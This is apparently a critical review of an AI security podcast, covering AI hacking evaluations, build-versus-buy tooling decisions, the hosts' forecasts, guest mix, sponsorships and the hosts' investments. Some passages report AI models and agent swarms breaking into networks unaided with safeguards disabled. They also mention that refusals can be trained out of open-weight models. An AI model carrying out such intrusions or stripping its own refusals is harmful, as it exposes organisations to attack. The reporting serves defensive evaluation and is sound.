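That supports the advice to assume a breach, since the other layers of defence still work when one fails. However, this is Visa's assessment of its own security, and few companies have its budget. Taneja and Kumaraswamy cite Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing participants found in a month. They argue that the hard part is now confirming that an attacker could use a flaw, fixing it and then proving that the attack route is closed. Visa measures the time this takes. In August, Visa (2026) extended its open-source harness from finding flaws to fixing them and validating the fixes.

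Operators of power plants and other critical infrastructure often can't move that fast because they struggle to test patches on their customised equipment, if they can patch it at all, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. Defenders also can't patch a flaw that its discoverer keeps secret. The show's September episode on the Black Hat conference is titled "Why Threat Researchers Are Hoarding Zero-Days", and such hoarding would make decoys and internal barriers more valuable.

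Later tests suggest that the hosts were right to be alarmed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. In April, Mythos Preview had only just become the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network.

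The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. No defenders were watching the network. The result suggests that assuming a breach is sensible, but it can't show how well decoys or a quick response would have worked. It is also evidence against treating AI as a commodity, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network.

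### Build or buy

If a model can write a security tool in an afternoon, a CISO may wonder why to pay a vendor for one. Rajan and Sima have repeatedly discussed this question since at least December 2025, when they talked about CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that finds and patches flaws.

According to the notes, Ceylan prefers building custom tools until vendors can out-innovate her own engineers. An in-house team knows the company's systems and can change a tool the same day. Nick Reva, who runs engineering security at the delivery company DoorDash, also stressed speed, which mattered more than money in his decision, according to the notes. The hosts' January 2026 episode included an example of AI fixing 1,000 vulnerabilities in two days.

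The December episode presents the case for buying tools rather than building them in-house. According to its notes, a prototype is easy to build, but keeping it reliable is "very, very difficult", and in-house projects often fail after 18 months of hidden costs. Someone has to repair the tool when a data source changes, retest it when a new model comes out and answer for its mistakes. The hosts also suspected that some teams build tools mainly to win budget and promotions. Joe Diamond, chief executive of the security company Axonius, argued in June 2026 that AI can connect two products in minutes but can't operate and maintain the result. He has a product to sell, but two open-source projects support his point about maintenance. Visa's test suite is in its fifth generation, and Trail of Bits set aside a significant part of its $3 million prize to maintain Buttercup.

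Buying has its own risks. According to the notes to Wu's panel, more than 70 start-ups offer AI analysts or threat hunters, and many AI start-ups hide human workers behind their software. The panel suggested asking vendors for proof that paying customers use the product at scale, and testing an agent as one would assess an employee. In March the hosts' first question for any vendor was whether its product has an API, which lets a customer's own software use it.

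They ended up recommending two or three large platforms, with a small internal team building on top of them. The 7 October episode fits this plan, since it covers building an MCP server that gives agents security information. In a published excerpt, a speaker recalls the principle that a machine can't be held accountable, and recommends defining an agent's job, listing what it may access, and enforcing that list through the agent's identity and network connections. A company can also adapt free tools like Visa's, but it still needs people who understand them.

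Sima expects the market to shrink. In June 2026 he predicted a "forest fire" among security start-ups that would spare those with special hardware, regulatory expertise or a product that improves as more customers join. The Mythos episode raised the possibility that 60% of older vendors would not survive. Neither set of notes gives a date by which this should happen, so both forecasts would be hard to prove wrong.

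### The hosts' score for 2025

In December 2025, Rajan and Sima reviewed their predictions for the year and gave themselves nine out of nine. The chapter list labels eight of them:

| Forecast for 2025 | What would have proved it wrong |
|---|---|
| Few mature AI systems in production | Reliable systems in wide use, though the hosts exempted "narrow use cases" |
| SOC automation has the most impact | Another use saving more time or money |
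| AI red teaming grows | A fall in spending or hiring |
| AI moves into browsers and operating systems | No major release by December |
| Data security does well | Flat or falling sales |
| More rules and products tied to one country | No new restrictions of this kind |
| "Agentic AI" is overhyped | Nothing definite |
| CISOs should not hire "AI engineers" yet | Nothing, because this is advice |

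The forecast about browsers was the easiest to test, since a year without a major release would have proved it wrong. The first two forecasts made real claims, but the notes give no way to measure them. Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's CISO, offered some independent support for the second in a June 2025 episode. According to the episode's notes, security operations teams lead other security teams in adopting AI, though this is evidence of use rather than impact. Most of the other forecasts predicted a direction but not an amount, at a time when interest in AI was already rising.

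The wording also seems to have become firmer. In the January 2025 notes, data security "might be" the year's real winner, and by December it was the winner. The January notes also mentioned agentic AI's potential to transform security operations, but not hype. The hosts may well have expressed doubts on air, but a perfect score would mean more if they had written down each forecast beforehand with a probability and a way to test it.

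### The forecasts for 2026

The predictions for 2026 were riskier, and one has clearly failed. In January the hosts forecast a "capability plateau", with models getting better but not different. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the group's index of model capabilities, up from the previous high of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new score beat that trend.

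The phrase "better but not different" is somewhat defensible, because a higher score could reflect the same abilities made more reliable. It is harder to defend given the security tests, because a model that always breaks into a network its predecessor never could is different in the way that matters to a CISO. The hosts had effectively changed their minds by April, when the notes described Mythos's abilities as "unprecedented".

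The hosts expected the AI bubble to burst, but it had not by early December. The economist Jason Furman was still writing about a stock market boom in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November. At Black Hat in August, Forrester saw large booths from start-ups only a few months out of stealth, and warned that funding is no proof of quality. If this is a bubble, it seems to be still inflating. The hosts also floated the disappearance of OpenAI as a bold prediction, but OpenAI made both of the models that beat the UK institute's network.

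Their other main worry was an "Age of Zombies", in which thousands of in-house tools stop working properly after the employees who made them with AI have left. This is plausible, and the maintenance problems central to the build-or-buy debate support it. But nobody has published a count of abandoned tools, and 2026 was probably too early to expect one. If these tools take about 18 months to fail, as the hosts estimated, one built in January 2026 would last until the middle of 2027.

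## Guests, sponsors and the hosts' investments

Much of the show's advice is about what companies should buy, build or avoid, so listeners have reason to consider the speakers' commercial interests. Some guests run companies whose products they discuss, and both hosts have invested in start-ups.

### Who the guests are

The table below sorts episodes by the guest's job at the time. Vendor executives lead a company that sells security or AI development products, or one of its product lines. In-house staff protect their own employer's systems, or did so until recently. Researchers study attacks and defences for an employer, while independents are known mainly for their own writing, consulting or bug hunting. The first three columns cover the 50 episodes on the Spotify page. The last covers the five newest episodes in radio.de's listing of the *AI Security Podcast*, which gives a total of 70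 episodes by 4 December 2026.

| Who appears | Feb–Dec 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2026 | 28 Oct–4 Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor executives | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| In-house security staff | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Researchers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independents | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The hosts alone | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Vendor executives account for 10 of the 33 episodes with outside guests. Five of those 10 came out in the first six months of 2026, when the show had nine guest episodes in all. No independents appeared in those months, although Daniel Miessler, an independent, has been on the show four times, more than any other guest. The tilt towards vendors may have been temporary. All three outside guests since late October were in-house staff, as was Visa's CISO on 2 October. But neither listing covers July to mid-October, and the numbers are small.

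The table's categories also overlap. Two of the researchers, Michael Brown and Rob Ragan, work for firms that sell security testing. Adrian Ludwig counts as in-house because he was the CISO of Tools for Humanity, but his March 2025 episode on digital identity covered World ID, the company's system for proving that someone is human. Chris Jones, who appeared in November 2026, runs security at Axonius, and his episode notes recommend "platforms like Axonius". Counting everyone whose employer sells AI or security products as a vendor would raise the vendor total to about 20 of the first 30 guest episodes.

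Vendor interviews tend to centre on a problem that the guest's company sells a product to solve. In January 2026 Dev Rishi of Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, said that one of three fears holding companies back was being unable to undo an agent's mistakes. The episode notes then describe "Agent Rewind", Rubrik's way of reversing them. According to the notes for Joe Diamond's June episode, which cite no source for the figure, most organisations have a 40% "blind spot" in their records of their own equipment and software. His company, Axonius, helps them find what is missing.

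These commercial ties don't make the guests wrong. People often start companies because they noticed a real problem, and Graham Neray's comparison of ways to give an agent authority is useful even to people who never buy from Oso. A vendor's estimate of how common or urgent the problem is deserves more caution. Box also has a reputation to protect, but it published enough about its alert-handling agent for outsiders to see what its 38% figure left out.

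### Missing guests and the treatment of AI safety

The episode notes don't describe any of the 32 outside guests as an academic, a regulator or an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The closest are Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, who were the CISOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind when they appeared in late 2024. Their companies employ many alignment researchers, but a CISO's job is to protect the company and its models from intruders.

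The hosts did discuss government guidance in July 2024, when they compared the US standards agency NIST's security framework with those from Databricks and the OWASP Foundation. They used ChatGPT and Claude 3 for some of the summaries, including one that explained NIST's framework to a five-year-old. That is an entertaining introduction to a dry document, but someone who had worked on the framework could have explained the reasons for its recommendations.

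The oldest episode on the Spotify page, from February 2024, shows how the hosts approached AI safety. According to the *AI Security Podcast* notes, Sima questioned the direction of safety mechanisms and argued that too much regulation could hold back innovation and AI's capabilities. Miessler thought that people should accept some technological changes as inevitable and adapt to them. Neither argued for stricter safety measures, and no one else was on the episode to do so. The chapter list includes about three minutes on "uncensored" models, which have few or no built-in refusals. The second half of the episode is about risks to companies that use AI.

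By October of that year, Sima was chairing the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative, according to The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Beyond the Hype* (2024). AI Security Podcast has also discussed some safety questions since then. Its April 2026 episode on Claude Mythos Preview spent almost nine minutes on whether Anthropic should release the model at all.

The complaint about safety measures has persisted, though, and become more specific. An October 2025 chapter covers the grey area between AI safety and legitimate security research, and one from December 2026 argues that the guardrails on leading models "fail defenders". Sima could by then speak from experience, as Hadrian (2026), a US company that builds AI-powered factories, had appointed him chief security officer in June. The December notes describe a free, unannounced US government test of Hadrian's defences, in which a swarm of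 AI agents got in through an overlooked login route and had administrator access to live systems in under two hours. Rajan interviewed Sima about the test, and one lesson in the notes is that defenders should run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own machines.

The defenders' complaint is reasonable, because a model that refuses to analyse an attack is little help during one. But refusals also hinder attackers, and anyone with an open-weight model's files can train it not to refuse. A safety researcher could have challenged the hosts on how to balance those effects.

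Such a guest would also fit the show's usual subject. Sounil Yu warned about agents that cause harm without being attacked. This is an alignment problem, and the best evidence for it came from an alignment assessment by Anthropic.

### Sponsors and the advisory business

TechRiot, the show's publisher, makes some of its money by advising the kind of people who listen. Ashish Rajan co-founded TechRiot in July 2023, according to a copy of his professional profile on the recruitment site Stackforce. The profile describes TechRiot as an advisory business for security leaders in regulated industries. Its services include strategy, risk assessments, members-only events and help with "selecting the right vendors".

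The same profile invites security, cloud and AI brands to work with Rajan on podcast recordings, panels, workshops and webinars for executives. TechRiot helps buyers choose between vendors while its co-founder offers vendors access to buyers. This is a conflict of interest, since TechRiot could lose a partner by judging a vendor harshly. The arrangement is common in trade media and among industry analysts, and the profile openly describes both sides of the business.

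Only one of the 55 sets of episode notes names a sponsor. The notes to Neray's June 2026 episode end by thanking Oso, his own company. A few others include promotional details but don't mention sponsorship. The notes to an April 2024 interview with a SentinelOne vice-president end with a link to the company's Purple AI product, and Diamond's chapter list includes an Axonius feature called "Time Machine". These could reflect a commercial deal or just courtesy to a guest.

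The sister show, the *Cloud Security Podcast*, has similar sponsorships. Two of five episodes from February to April 2026 had named sponsors, Push Security and Beyond Identity, and in both the guest was the sponsor's chief executive, as with Oso. These sponsors get much more than an advertisement, because their chief executives are the subjects of the episodes. In its description, the show promises an "unbiased" education and bases its claim to honesty on not being owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. That independence is valuable, but it doesn't extend to the smaller security vendors that sponsor episodes.

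According to Rajan's profile, the *Cloud Security Podcast* gets about 15,000 "impressions" per episode. An impression usually means that something appeared on a screen, so sponsors can't assume that each episode has an audience of 15,000.

### The April 2026 panel

Rajan and Sima recorded their April 2026 panel, on spotting false claims, at an event run by the venture capital firm Decibel. The panellists were Edward Wu of Dropzone AI and Lou Manousos of Ent AI.

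Decibel had a stake in one of the two companies, Dropzone AI. Decibel's *Dropzone AI* announces the investment, and Dropzone AI said in a release that Decibel led its $3.5 million seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding. Chowdhry's *Dropzone AI* (2025) reports that Decibel also took part in a $37 million round in July 2025. It is unclear whether Decibel has invested in Ent AI.

Rajan also featured both companies on the *Cloud Security Podcast* around that time. Wu appeared on 6 March, and Ent AI's co-founder Brandon Dixon appeared on 14 April, the day before the panel came out. The notes for those two interviews list no sponsor.

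The panel was advising CISOs on how to judge companies like the panellists' own. One of its tests was whether a company can prove it has paying customers. Dropzone can pass this easily, since Chowdhry reports that more than 100 enterprises used it by July 2025, but a newer rival with a better product might fail.

The advice is still sound, and a CISO can apply it to Dropzone as easily as to any other vendor. An independent panellist might have added tests that are harder for an established vendor to pass, such as reinvestigating a sample of the alerts its agent had closed.

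### What the hosts have invested in

Sima's firm, WhiteRabbit, is a venture studio, which means that it helps to create companies as well as fund them. Fundable's *WhiteRabbit Ventures*, an entry in an investor database, says it dates from 2024 and lists two investments, Helmet Security and Spectrum Security. Rajan's profile lists personal stakes in Tessl, Instasecure and Nightvision. Nobody from the last two appears among the guests in the 55 episodes, but Helmet, Spectrum and Tessl all have some connection with the show:

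| Company | Host's connection | Related episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tessl | Rajan's profile lists a seed investment from May 2024 | Founder Guy Podjarny was a guest in August 2024 and June 2025 |
| Helmet Security | WhiteRabbit's investment became public in December 2025 | The hosts discussed MCP risks in April and May 2025 |
| Spectrum Security | WhiteRabbit helped to create it, and it launched publicly in April 2026 | Co-founder Dylan Williams was a guest in February 2025 |

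Helmet Security finds and monitors a company's MCP connections and blocks those that break company policy. It announced $9 million in funding from SYN Ventures and WhiteRabbit. Arghire also reported the funding in *Helmet Security Emerges From Stealth Mode With $9 Million in Funding*. In the company's announcement, Sima, WhiteRabbit's founder, called communication between AI systems a "critical foundation" for the next generation of technology. About eight months earlier, he and Rajan had predicted a market for MCP firewalls, and part of Helmet's product could fairly be called one.

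That sequence may be innocent, since an investor who expects MCP to cause security problems will naturally talk about them and look for a company that solves them. Others were worried too, including Joseph Thacker, whose April 2025 interview has a chapter on MCP security. The public record does not show when Sima became involved with Helmet, so he may have had no stake when he made the prediction.

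Sima had a larger role at Spectrum, which automates the writing, testing and repair of detection rules. Arghire reports in *Spectrum Security Emerges From Stealth Mode With $19 Million* that the company raised $19 million in seed funding from TechOperators, WhiteRabbit and others. According to TechOperators' *Why We Invested in Spectrum*, Sima and his WhiteRabbit colleague Nir Polak identified the problem, checked it with CISOs they knew, brought the founders together and helped design the company.

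Williams, one of those founders, had discussed AI and detection rules on the show 14 months before Spectrum's launch. Arghire says the company was founded in 2025 but gives no month, so Williams and Sima could have been planning it when they recorded the interview, or the interview could have helped bring them together. TechOperators says Williams had earned his reputation among practitioners before the company existed, which would be reason enough to invite him.

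The case for disclosure is clearer for episodes recorded after an investment, because the host then has something to gain. In June 2026, two months after Spectrum's launch, the hosts ended an episode with a chapter on automating detections. The notes don't mention Spectrum. TechOperators says Spectrum cut the time needed to write a detection in customers' systems from 121 days to under 30 minutes. The show tells CISOs to question claims like this one, which comes from an investor and omits the number of customers it covers.

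There is less evidence for Rajan's stake in Tessl, which makes tools for AI-assisted software development. The only source is the profile copied by Stackforce, which gives no amount. If the date is right, Rajan had been an investor for two or three months when Podjarny first came on the show. The notes for the second interview link to Tessl but don't mention the investment.

The two men also have an older connection through Snyk, the security company Podjarny founded. SANS Institute's *Ashish Rajan* (2022) described Rajan as Snyk's principal cloud security advocate. Podjarny is prominent in software security and would be an obvious guest anyway.

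Rajan and Sima may have mentioned their stakes on air, since a few hundred words of notes leave out most of a 50-minute conversation. The omission therefore doesn't show that they hid anything. They also discuss WhiteRabbit openly. The February 2026 notes call it Sima's venture fund, and the episode has a four-minute chapter on how he used AI to design its branding. Still, someone deciding whether to listen would learn from the notes that Oso paid for an episode, but not that a host may own part of a guest's company, which one extra line could disclose.

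### How the hosts treat vendors

The hosts do not seem to use the show to promote their investments. They mainly advise buyers to rely on two or three large platforms and build the rest in-house, which would leave little room for start-ups like Helmet and Spectrum. In March 2026, three months after Helmet announced its funding, the show used a chapter title that described MCP's status as a "gold standard" as a myth. In November Sima described building eight agents, each specialised in one vendor's product, in four hours. The hosts also had Wu on the panel in the month Spectrum launched, although Spectrum's lead investor argues that AI triage of the kind Dropzone sells only speeds up wrong answers when the underlying detections are poor.

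The hosts are often rude about vendors in general. The notes for an episode released in March, just before the RSA Conference, say that 70% of companies selling "AI agent security" can't define an agent. They give no source for the figure, which is best read as an expression of the hosts' irritation. More usefully, the episode discusses whether the money a start-up has raised is the only sign that buyers can trust it, and examines claims that an agent can do a job "end-to-end". An earlier episode that month included a chapter on using AI as leverage when negotiating with vendors.

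In-house guests have made this advice more specific. In November 2026, Mohit Bansal, who manages security engineering at the website-building company Webflow, said he would buy tools now for permanent problems, such as checking the outside code that a product depends on, but would wait for the market to settle on problems that are only temporarily hard, such as building AI agents for security operations centres. His view counts against both Dropzone's product and the enthusiasm often expressed on the show for automating that work. Bansal also warned that many AI security tools work well within their own area but can't trace an incident from one area to the next.

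The show also gives advice to vendors. Almost 12 minutes of the May 2025 RSA recap were about how a company can get a CISO's attention at the conference, and Heather Ceylan's interview has a chapter on the biggest mistake start-ups make when pitching to people like her. The hosts evidently expect some listeners to be vendors, though buyers can also learn from these discussions how vendors try to win them over.
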